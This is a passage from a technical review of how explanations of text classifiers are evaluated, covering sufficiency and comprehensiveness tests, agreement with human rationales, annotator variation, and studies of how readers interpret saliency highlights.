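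The first term of the classifier's training loss penalises wrong labels. The second penalises differences between the human rationale *a*, a string of ones and zeros, and the attention weights *â* in the model's last layer. The F1 score of this classifier was then divided by that of a classifier trained without rationales. The test texts came without rationales.

Attention regularisation raised the average F1 score in six of the 14 versions for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. These gains were consistent across training runs in 83% of cases for BERT, 43% for Pythia, 25% for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. BERT gained most in detecting arguments on new topics, where its F1 rose by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to its score of 0.81 on familiar topics. Pythia's F1 on the same task fell by 7%.

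Sufficiency did not predict these results. Across the six datasets, the correlation between BERT's average sufficiency scores and its gains from attention regularisation was −0.49. Lower scores went with larger gains, as expected, but with six data points the correlation is far from significant (p = 0.33). The other models showed weak correlations or none. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how easily a model learned to recognise rationale tokens.

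For individual texts, Kamp and colleagues found the opposite of what they had expected. They compared the 10% of texts with the highest sufficiency scores with the 10% with the lowest. On the task where attention regularisation had helped BERT most, the regularised BERT classified 95% of the high-scoring texts correctly but only 33% of the low-scoring ones. On the task where it had helped least, the figures were 69% and 54%. For the other three models, the gaps in accuracy between high-scoring and low-scoring texts on the corresponding pairs of tasks were 75 and 38 percentage points, 9 and 4, and 1 and −7. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which model had which gaps. The text gives the largest to GPT-Neo, which fits better with the strong correlations the paper reports for that model.

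Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency reflects how a rationale interacts with its context and is a weak indicator of how informative the rationale is in itself. However, part of the pattern follows from their formula, which uses the probability of the correct label. In a two-class task, this probability can fall by more than 0.5 only if it was above 0.5 on the full text, meaning the prediction was correct, and can rise by more than 0.5 only if it was below 0.5, meaning the prediction was wrong. They observed these same cut-offs for BERT on arguments about new topics. A score based on the predicted class would not be tied to correctness in this way.

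Attention regularisation may also be a poor test of whether a rationale is informative. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to attend to random tokens helped about as much as training it to attend to human rationales. Human rationales did better only at making models less sensitive to strong spurious correlations. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2025) studied similar training and found that relying more on plausible words did not seem to cause the gains on unfamiliar data. If random tokens can produce similar gains, the lack of a link between gains and sufficiency is weak evidence against sufficiency. Even so, without that link a developer can't use the score to choose which rationales to train on.

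### Several rationales can each be sufficient

A text often contains more than one set of words that would be enough for the prediction. Carter and colleagues look for all the evidence by collecting sets that don't overlap:

1. Mask the word whose removal leaves the model's output highest, and repeat until every word is masked.
2. Restore the words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches the threshold. The restored words form the first sufficient set.
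3. Mask that set for good and repeat both steps on the remaining words. Stop when those words no longer reach the threshold together.

In one beer review, three separate sets of tokens were each enough for a positive prediction about the aroma. An evaluator who tested only one of them would get a good sufficiency score and learn nothing about the other two. Masking all the sets is guaranteed to change the decision, unless they cover the whole text, so together they give a fuller account of the evidence than any one of them.

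The number of sufficient sets depends on how the model combines words. If its output is the maximum of several scores, each based on different words and each high enough alone, the procedure finds one set per score. If its output is the minimum of the scores, the procedure finds a single set containing all the words. When sets may overlap, their number can be very large. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reports 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons for the classification of one image of a handwritten digit. It defines a sufficient reason more strictly, as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Some of the reasons for this image were very dissimilar, and the paper concludes that giving just one is not informative enough.

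*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines the complete reason for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". In its example, a classifier admits an applicant who passed the entrance exam and has two other relevant characteristics. The exam plus either characteristic would have been enough, so there are two sufficient reasons, and both include the exam. A rationale with the exam and one other characteristic would be sufficient, but only the exam was necessary. Sufficiency alone doesn't show which parts of a rationale were necessary. Computing the complete reason is infeasible for a neural classifier with a long input, so evaluators usually see only one of many possible rationales.

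Sufficiency also can't show whether a rationale contains words that contribute nothing. Adding "the" and "is" to "but acting superb" would probably leave its score unchanged. Carton and colleagues therefore remove a growing share of a rationale's tokens at random, from 0% to 100%, and plot how its normalised scores fall. They read the two curves together:

| Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls | Likely explanation |
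|---|---|---|
| Quickly | Quickly | The rationale is concise |
| Slowly | Quickly | Several words give the same evidence |
| Slowly | Slowly | Many words are irrelevant |
| Quickly | Slowly | The words work only in combination |

Comprehensiveness falls quickly as words are removed from the rationale if single words are strong evidence, because each removed word returns to the remaining text and supports the prediction there. On this reading, the human rationales for film reviews were mostly redundant, while those for e-SNLI mostly depended on combinations of words.

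### When the selection gives away the label

A rationale can be sufficient because the way its words were selected reveals the label. The risk is greatest in models with a selector that picks words and a predictor that classifies the text from those words alone, like the system of Lei and colleagues. Jacovi and Goldberg describe three ways the selector can pass on a label it has already inferred. It can use the position of the selected words, use an arbitrary code such as commas for one class and full stops for another, or select words with no evidence for any class, so that the predictor falls back on its default. Normalised sufficiency would expose the third method, because the rationale would do no better than an empty input.

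They looked for arbitrary codes by training a classifier to recover each model's decision from little more than counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and words. For Lei and colleagues' design on film reviews, counts from the selected text predicted the decision 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for counts from the full text. Selection made these counts more informative about the decision, but this doesn't prove that the predictor used them.

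A selector can also produce a misleading rationale from ordinary words. In the review of the film about Iran, suppose the selector classifies the review as "negative" because of "Iran" but passes on only "disappointed". That word is not generally conclusive evidence of a negative review, but if the selector passes it on only after choosing "negative", the predictor learns during training that it always means "negative". The rationale is then perfectly sufficient even though it omits the word that determined the classification.

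Jacovi and Goldberg solve this by reversing the order. The model first classifies the full text, a selector then picks words, and the model classifies those words alone to check that the prediction is the same. The selection can't have caused the decision, because the decision came first. A sufficiency test of a saliency map for an ordinary classifier follows the same order.

An attribution method scores words for the class the classifier predicted. If the classifier predicted "positive" for a long review with both praise and criticism, the method can pick out the praise, which will get a good sufficiency score because the classifier will predict "positive" from praise alone. An evaluator can check for this by using the method to find the top words for "negative" and running the classifier on those. If it confidently predicts "negative", the review contains sufficient rationales for both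 classes, and the first rationale's good score doesn't explain why the classifier predicted "positive" for the whole review.

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that many highlights would pass their confirmation step, and want the selector to choose a meaningful one. They propose contrastive explanations, which explain why the model chose one class over another specific class. For a post labelled "hateful", the words that rule out "normal" may include every insult, while the words that rule out "offensive" may include only those that target a group.

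### Choosing a criterion for the use

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same rationales in opposite orders, as the earlier example with four words showed. In the same paper, Shanklin and colleagues prove that a third criterion, infidelity, can conflict with both. It treats the numbers in a saliency map as predictions of how far the output will fall when an evaluator changes the input, and measures the average squared error. If the evaluator removes one word at a time, it is

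infidelity = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − [p(c | x) − p(c | x without word i)])²

where *sᵢ* is the map's score for word *i*. In the example, removing one word lowers the probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05. Three saliency maps for this model, each with its two highest-scoring words as the rationale, get these results:

| Map | Scores for words 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
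|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each map is the best by one criterion.

Shanklin and colleagues think the criteria measure different things, rather than one being right and the others faulty. A faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but a highlight doesn't specify the claim. It could mean that the highlighted words were enough for the prediction, that the prediction depended on them, or that the scores predict the effects of changes to the input. The evaluator has to decide which claim to test and justify the choice by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

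Their case study is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. One proposed method uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score between the applicant and an approved profile among the possible reasons, then reports those with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. The method assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would not know from the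 notice to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should rank reasons by the effect of changing each one alone. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so such a ranking would leave out both. The purpose of the notice is a reason against using the Shapley ranking in the first case, but it doesn't determine what rule should replace it.

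Suppose a classifier flags an online comment and the comment is removed. A moderator who wants to know whether the highlighted words are enough for the classifier to flag it needs a sufficiency test. If a user asks whether the comment would have stayed up without those words, the evaluator needs a comprehensiveness test instead. Evaluators should decide what the highlight is meant to show before they compute scores, because otherwise they can pick whichever criterion makes their explanation look best.

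## Measuring plausibility against annotators and readers

Unlike sufficiency and comprehensiveness, plausibility depends on human judgment. Evaluators can measure it directly by showing readers explanations and recording whether they find them convincing, but this takes a new study for every attribution method. Most evaluators instead collect human rationales once and measure how much each machine rationale overlaps with them. For the example review, suppose an annotator marks "acting is superb" as the reason for "positive". The machine rationale, "but acting superb", contains two of those three words.

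### What annotators mark

Annotators can mark enough evidence to justify a label, or all of it. The original annotators of the film reviews knew they didn't have to mark everything. DeYoung and colleagues later paid others to mark all the evidence in some of the reviews, and the marked share of the text rose from about 7% to 19%. For clinical trial reports it rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. Exhaustive marking is slow. The medical professionals who read the trial reports averaged 31 minutes on each.

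Incomplete rationales can lower the plausibility scores of good highlights. If a review praises the acting at the start and the script at the end, and the annotator marks only the acting, a map that highlights the script is penalized even though that praise is also evidence for a positive label.

Agreement with annotators also depends on how much text they mark at a time. In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the average piece of evidence is about 30 tokens long, while in e-SNLI it is shorter than two. A saliency map that highlights only the decisive word in a 30-token piece of evidence covers about 3% of the human rationale. Annotation rules can also limit agreement. For neutral pairs in e-SNLI, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence, so a map's highlights in the first sentence can't match theirs, even if the classifier relied on those words.

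Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the instructions matter. They gave Amazon Mechanical Turk workers 100 film-review sentences from SST-2 and 100 multiple-choice commonsense questions from CoS-E, along with the correct answers, and asked them to mark the important words. Switching between "words" and "parts" in the instructions made no clear difference, nor did switching between text that "supports" the answer and text that is "critical for predicting" it. Workers who had seen examples with long phrases marked went on to mark longer stretches themselves. The shortest rationales came from a more precise instruction, to mark a word if removing it would make the worker less confident of the answer.

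Some attribution methods agreed better with the rationales from one instruction than with those from another, so a ranking of methods by plausibility depends partly on the wording of the task. Under the removal instruction, for example, people have to imagine what occlusion does to the classifier.

Worker quality was a larger problem. Chiang and Lee warned workers that they would reject any answer with no marked words, but about 17% of the CoS-E answers from workers with an approval rate above 80% on earlier tasks were still empty. Requiring a rate above 95% cut this to 1.7%, but some workers still marked only the first word or random function words and punctuation. Chiang and Lee eventually selected reliable workers by hand for their main experiments.

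### Labels with nothing to mark

Some labels, such as "normal" in *HateXplain*, rest on the absence of something. For that dataset, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 social media posts and had three annotators label each one as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose "hateful" or "offensive", two or three annotators highlighted the words that could justify the label. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens per post on average, while the average post in the whole dataset has 23.4. The annotators who highlighted a post weren't always the ones who had labelled it.

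Nearly 40% of the posts in HateXplain are normal, and these have no rationales because annotators had nothing to mark. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) leaves neutral tweets out of the main version of its dataset because they have no rationales either. Plausibility scores on such datasets cover only some of the classifier's decisions. If a classifier calls a normal post offensive because it names an ethnic group, the highlight might expose the mistake, but there is no human rationale to compare it with.

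The labels can be wrong, and then the rationales are wrong too. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and judged 335 of them problematic (56% of those reviewed and 17% of the test set), including "normal" posts that contained derogatory language about a group. They reviewed only posts where the model had disagreed with the label, so the share of bad labels among all posts is probably well below 56%.

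### How far annotators agree

Two annotators who mark few words will agree on most of a text by leaving the same words unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here *pₒ* is the share of tokens on which the two annotators agree, and *pₑ* is the share expected if each had marked as many tokens as they did, but at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Suppose one annotator marks "acting is superb" in the nine-word review and the other marks only "superb". They agree on seven of the nine words, or 78%, but chance would give 63%, so kappa is only 0.40.

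DeYoung and colleagues report kappas for six of the ERASER datasets, ranging from 0.62 (CoS-E and the yes-no questions about Wikipedia passages) to 0.85 (FEVER). The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. Some of the others are inflated because they compare each annotator with a majority that includes that annotator's own vote. Each film review had two annotators, so a majority presumably required both to mark a word. Each annotator would then cover the majority rationale almost by definition, which would explain their average recall of 0.989.

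Agreement is lower for hate speech. Muscato and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for any number of annotators, as 0.49 for the rationales in HateXplain and 0.42 for the labels. Mathew and colleagues reported 0.46 for their annotations. For HateBRXplain, the dataset of Portuguese comments, two experts reached 0.62 for rationales and 0.75 for labels. Annotators therefore agreed slightly more on rationales than on labels in English, but more on labels in Portuguese.

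Agreement between annotators limits how well a machine rationale can score. On the yes-no questions, individual annotators had an average F1 of 0.62 against the majority. An attribution method that scores 0.62 therefore agrees with the majority about as well as a typical annotator does, even though the score looks mediocre against a maximum of 1.

### Turning several annotators into one reference

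When annotators disagree, the evaluator has to combine their marks. Suppose three people annotate the example review. One marks "acting is superb", a second marks only "superb", and the third marks "but the acting is superb".

| Rule | Human rationale |
|---|---|
| Intersection: words that all three marked | superb |
| Majority: words that at least two marked | acting is superb |
| Union: words that anyone marked | but the acting is superb |
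| Graded: share of annotators who marked each word | but ⅓, the ⅓, acting ⅔, is ⅔, superb 1 |

Majority voting, the usual way to combine annotators' marks, discards a word that only one person found hateful, even if that person recognised a coded insult that the others missed. The union keeps the insult but also every careless mark, and Chiang and Lee's experience suggests that there can be many. The intersection is the strictest rule and leaves nothing if one annotator marked none of the words the others did.

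Graded rationales avoid a cut-off. For training, Mathew and colleagues turn the share *vᵢ* of annotators who marked token *i* into a weight:

weightᵢ = exp(vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/τ)

The weights add up to 1, like attention weights. Lowering the temperature τ shifts more weight to the marked words. At τ = 1, a word that everyone marked weighs 2.7 times as much as a word that no one marked, and at τ = 0.2 it weighs about 148 times as much.

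### Token F1, IoU and AUPRC

Three measures of overlap are in common use. Token F1 balances precision, the share of the machine's words that the human also marked, and recall, the share of the human's words that the machine found:

token F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, the machine rationale contains "but", "acting" and "superb", and the human rationale contains "acting", "is" and "superb". Two of the three words in each match, so precision, recall and token F1 are all ⅔, or about 0.67.

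Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the number of shared words by the number of words in either rationale. The example has two shared words out of four, so IoU is 0.50. For a single text the two measures contain the same information, because

token F1 = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU)

In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues instead use IoU to compare spans, meaning unbroken stretches of marked text. They count a predicted span as a match only if its IoU with a human span is above 0.5, then compute an F1 score from the matches. The machine rationale in the example has three one-word spans. "Acting" and "superb" each cover one third of the human span and "but" covers none of it, so the score is 0. If the evaluator kept the top five words instead of three, the rationale would also include "thin" and the second "is". "Acting is superb" would then be a single span that matches the human span exactly, and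 the score would rise to 0.67. Span matching therefore tends to give saliency maps low scores, because they often skip the small words inside a phrase.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, uses the ranking of all tokens, so the evaluator does not have to choose *k*. The curve shows how precision changes as recall grows down the ranking. Average precision, a common way to compute the area, is the mean of the precision values at the rank of each word that the human marked. The ranking in the example starts with "superb", "but", "acting", "thin" and the second "is". The marked words are at ranks 1, 3 and 5, where precision is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, so average precision is 0.76.

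One machine rationale for one review thus scores 0.67, 0.50, 0 or 0.76. The way of combining annotators changes the scores again:

| Human rationale | Token F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Majority | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Union | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Average precision can move in the opposite direction from token F1. Against the intersection, average precision is 1 because "superb" is the top-ranked word, while token F1 is at its lowest.

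The rule for cutting off the map matters as well. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, compared machine rationales with the union of the annotators' marks. They built the machine rationales either from the top-ranked words or from all words with a score above a threshold. On posts that mix Hindi and English, LIME had an IoU of 0.27 with the top-ranked words and 0.11 with the threshold. Integrated Gradients had 0.14 and 0.12, so LIME was far ahead under one rule and slightly behind under the other. (They had trained a separate classifier with each method, so the comparison between methods also reflects differences between classifiers.)

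Readers can use the formula that links IoU and token F1 to quickly check published tables. When both are averages over the same texts with the same cut-off, the average token F1 can't exceed the value the formula gives for the average IoU. For LIME with a threshold, Qureshi and colleagues report an IoU of 0.11 and a token F1 of 0.34, but the formula gives a maximum F1 of 0.20 for that IoU. The figures probably come from different thresholds or different ways of averaging.

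### What random words would score

A plausibility score is hard to interpret without a chance level, which depends on how many words the annotators marked. If they marked three words in a nine-word review, choosing three words at random would match one of them on average, for a token F1 of about 0.33. Highlighting the whole review would give perfect recall and a precision of 0.33, for a token F1 of 0.50. If the annotators had marked 80% of the words, highlighting everything would score 0.89.

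For average precision, a random ranking of *n* tokens, of which the annotator marked *m*, has an expected score of

(1/n) · [Hₙ + (n − Hₙ) · (m − 1)/(n − 1)], where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

In a long text, the expected average precision of a random ranking is close to *m*/*n*, the share of words that are marked. In a short text it is higher, because one chance hit near the top raises the score a lot. For three marked words out of nine it is 0.49, so the score of 0.76 is less impressive than it looks.

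DeYoung and colleagues computed AUPRC for random scores next to their attribution methods:

| Dataset | Marked share of tokens | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 1% | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Movies | 9%, or 19% if exhaustive | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 |
| FEVER | 20% | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 |
| e-SNLI | 27% | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 |
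| CoS-E | 27% | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 |

LIME's 0.280 on film reviews is hardly better than chance. Its highest score in the table, 0.544 on CoS-E, is below the random score of 0.594. That random score is puzzling, because with about 7 marked tokens out of 28 the formula gives only about 0.33, so short texts alone can't account for it. Raw scores from different datasets are not comparable without a chance level for each. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) uses the better practice of including a random baseline when it compares machine rationales with human ones.

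### Changing the rationales changes the results

Muscato and colleagues examined how much depends on the choice between majority, union and graded rationales. They trained hate-speech classifiers on each version and scored the models' attention weights for plausibility. One design, called MRP, first learns to fill in hidden parts of the human rationales and then learns the labels. Another, called SRA, learns the labels while matching its attention to the rationales. These are some of the results for the English posts in HateXplain:

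| Model and training rationales | IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRP, majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| MRP, union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| SRA, majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| SRA, random tokens | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| SRA, graded | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

For MRP, switching from majority to union more than tripled IoU F1 but cut AUPRC by two thirds, so the two measures support opposite conclusions about the switch. Across all the model versions in English, IoU F1 had a correlation of 0.01 with AUPRC and 0.78 with token F1.

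The paper doesn't make entirely clear what the IoU F1 column measures. It defines IoU F1 as 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), which equals token F1. Since the IoU F1 and token F1 columns differ so much, the IoU F1 scores probably come from span matching, as in ERASER. It is also unclear whether the human reference changed along with the training rationales.

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer representations, such as graded and union rationales, generally do better. The plausibility scores only partly support this. In English, the graded SRA model had the best token F1 and AUPRC, but a version trained on randomly sampled tokens had the best IoU F1. On the Portuguese comments, where annotators agreed more, the plain majority version of SRA scored highest on all three measures (0.716, 0.745 and 0.831). Each result comes from a single random seed. The stronger finding is that plausibility measures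 can contradict each other, so researchers should report more than one and state how they combined the annotators' rationales.

### Gaps between targeted groups

An average can also hide differences between kinds of text. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) compares plausibility across the groups that posts in HateXplain target. It defines the explanation fairness gap as the difference between the highest and lowest average AUPRC among the groups. For BERT with Integrated Gradients, the average was 0.58 for posts about women and 0.47 for posts about refugees, a gap of 0.11, although the paper gives it as 0.08.

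A moderator who relies on the highlights would then get less help with posts about refugees. To narrow the gap, Talukdar and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier with two additions. One is a penalty that makes it harder to infer the targeted group from the model's internal vectors, and the other is an extra task of predicting the human rationales. With Integrated Gradients, this gave the following results:

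| Training | AUPRC | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| With rationales | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| With the group penalty | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| With both | 0.59 | 0.030 |

Most of the reduction in the gap came from the penalty, while the rationales did the most to raise overall agreement. A stronger penalty reduced the gap further, to 0.024, but slightly lowered accuracy.

The gap is hard to interpret because Talukdar and colleagues don't correct for chance. In a post of 23 tokens, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.28 if annotators marked four tokens and 0.39 if they marked seven. That difference is as large as the gap between women and refugees, so the gap could arise if annotators marked more words in posts about women. With SHAP instead of Integrated Gradients, the differences between groups for BERT were not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and agreement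 was lowest for Jewish people rather than refugees. Refugees are also one of the smaller groups in the data, which makes their average less certain.

Their other measure, which they call IOU-F1, is plain IoU. They select every token that scores at or above the post's median, which is at least half of the tokens, while annotators marked about a quarter. Even a perfect ranking would get only about 0.46 on a typical post, and a random one about 0.19, so BERT's average of 0.26 is low but not as low as it seems. If at least half of the tokens have no positive score, the median is zero and the rule selects the entire post.

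The groups in this study are the targets of the posts. The results don't show whether members of those groups find the explanations more or less plausible. Testing that would require annotators or readers from each group.

### How readers see a highlight

Overlap with annotators' rationales is used as a proxy for how convincing readers find an explanation, but the two can differ because a reader only has to accept a rationale, not produce one. In a small study by Muscato and colleagues, five people rated the plausibility of explanations for 40 posts from 1 to 5. One explanation highlighted the insulting words in a post about Muslims, but also "if", "do", "my" and "who". Four people gave it a 4 and one gave it a 3, though token F1 would have penalised each of the extra words. Readers also don't always agree with each other. Another explanation, for a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy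 Scouts, got scores from 1 to 4.

Readers may also misjudge the saliency map itself. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed people sentences with each word on a red background that was darker for higher saliency scores. Participants rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it was to the model. In the main study, 50 people rated words in 150 short English reviews. The saliency scores were random, so any word could have any colour. Schuff and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how each property of a word or sentence shifted the ratings when the colour stayed the same.

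They repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again with 60 people and real scores from Integrated Gradients. Colour had by far the strongest effect, as it should. These other factors also had statistically significant effects:

| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
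| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Place of the sentence in the series | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's score in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative sentiment | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes |
| Position of the word in its sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

Word length was the only factor that affected ratings every time. In the main study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that longer words catch the eye because their coloured area is larger. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose gradually as participants worked through the series.

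The sentiment effect is the most relevant to plausibility. Participants rated strongly positive or negative words higher than neutral words of the same colour, apparently because they confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 after wondering why a full stop would be important. If "but" and "superb" had the same colour in the example review, readers would probably think "superb" was more important. A map that highlights an implausible word might therefore seem more plausible than it is, because readers discount the word that should make them suspicious.

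Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections. The first replaced the coloured backgrounds with a bar for each word, so that long words no longer got more ink, and this removed the effect of word length. The second used their statistical model to predict which words readers would overrate or underrate, then made those words paler or darker until the predicted ratings were correct. This removed the drift over the series but created a new distortion related to word length. Neither correction fixed most of the other effects, and readers shown the bars still judged a word by its rank in the sentence.

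Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems to readers. In a similar study, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether, for example, the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems. They used 150 Wikipedia sentences and 100 participants, of whom 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores for a fact-checking model.

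Jacovi and colleagues found that an important neighbour can make a word seem more important (assimilation) or less important (contrast). With random scores, a word of medium colour seemed closer in importance to the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase, and further in importance from neighbours outside the phrase. With SHAP scores, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead. The exact pattern is uncertain, and several of the effects in the random-score experiment were only just significant (p = 0.038 and 0.049). The effect of word length was much clearer, and they confirmed it with both kinds of scores.

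They describe their study as a proof of existence for one setting, with English text, crowdworkers and coloured words. They don't test a remedy, but they question whether explanations should show scores word by word at all. Token F1 also works word by word, which weakens it as a measure of what convinces readers. It scores "acting", "is" and "superb" separately when a reader may see one phrase.

### Predicting what the model will do

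A more practical test measures whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour, a property called simulatability, rather than whether they like the highlight. The evaluator asks people to predict the model's outputs on new inputs, with and without the explanation, and compares how many predictions are correct.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran this test with a language model in the role of the reader. They took 1,204 pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passages and had three large language models answer them. Another model, GPT-5-mini, saw the passage, one question and the answer that the first model had given, and predicted how that model would answer the other question. In some runs it also received an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how far each type of explanation changed the share of exactly correct predictions,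 in percentage points:

| Explanation | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Both | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Naming the most important word didn't help. Naming three words helped only slightly, while naming three sentences raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Naming both the sentence and the word helped less than naming the sentence alone. When Hong and Roth had a language model rewrite the selected evidence as fluent prose, the gains were only about two points, so a fluent explanation isn't necessarily informative.

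Some of the largest gains may come from learning about the passage rather than the particular model. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. A different test by Hong and Roth was also less favourable to highlights. They trained a smaller model to imitate the answers, with or without explanations in its training data, and only step-by-step reasoning consistently helped.

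These results don't transfer directly to a highlighted review. The models were answering questions, where a single word out of context gives little information, whereas in a nine-word review a few words may be most of the evidence. GPT-5-mini also received the explanations as text, so it was not subject to the effects of colour and word length that Schuff and colleagues found in people. An equivalent test for a text classifier would show people the review with "but acting superb" highlighted and ask what the classifier would predict if "superb" became "fine". Their answers would show whether they had learned anything about the classifier, regardless of how convincing they found the highlight.

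## When plausibility and sufficiency come apart

A highlight can agree closely with annotators and still have almost no connection to the classifier's output. The clearest case in ERASER is Evidence Inference, where a classifier reads a report of a clinical trial and decides whether a treatment increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. The reports average about 4,800 tokens. DeYoung and colleagues got these results:

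| Token scores | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.506 | −0.002 | −0.023 |
| Gradient | 0.016 | 0.046 | −0.138 |
| LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.128 |
| Random | 0.014 | −0.001 | −0.026 |

Attention matched the passages that people marked far better than chance. But removing its top-ranked tokens made no difference to the prediction on average, even though the comprehensiveness score includes removals of up to half the report. The gradient agreed with annotators barely better than random scores did, yet it scored best on both faithfulness tests. The results were similar for the yes-no questions about Wikipedia passages, where attention had an AUPRC of 0.525, against 0.074 for random scores, but a comprehensiveness of only 0.010, below the gradient's 0.024 and LIME's 0.028.

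This result partly reflects the weakness of the classifier. The reports were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used an older recurrent network. A weak network may give high attention weights to the right passage and still fail to work out the answer from it. Its output would then depend little on any passage, and no saliency map could score well on comprehensiveness. The attention map would help a doctor find the relevant result in a long report, but it wouldn't explain the classifier's answer.

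### Human words that are not enough

If human rationales are the standard for saliency maps, they should do well on the tests that evaluators apply to maps. Carton and colleagues checked this on six datasets with four types of classifier. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but on five of the six datasets human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, two much simpler models. The rationales' comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa but very low for the simpler models.

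The simpler models may just have had less probability to lose, which normalisation is meant to correct for. The comparison therefore doesn't show that logistic regression reasons more like a person than RoBERTa does.

Carton and colleagues also examined individual texts with bad or misleading scores, and blamed the annotator for some and the metric for others. Their sufficiency scale is reversed, so 1 is best:

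| Text and human rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Blamed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about an album's release year; the marked evidence lacks the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 | Annotator |
| Comment with two personal attacks; only one is marked | 1.0 | 0.001 | Annotator |
| A man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying down" in the other; "sits" and "laying" are marked | 0.002 | 0.999 | Metric |
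| Harmless comment; nothing is marked | 0.971 | 0.0 | Metric |

In the album example, the marked text gives a date but doesn't connect it to the album in the claim. In the abusive comment, the attack the annotator missed is enough to keep the prediction unchanged. Both scores are correct, and both show that the rationale is incomplete. The harmless comment, discussed earlier, is an example of a default prediction.

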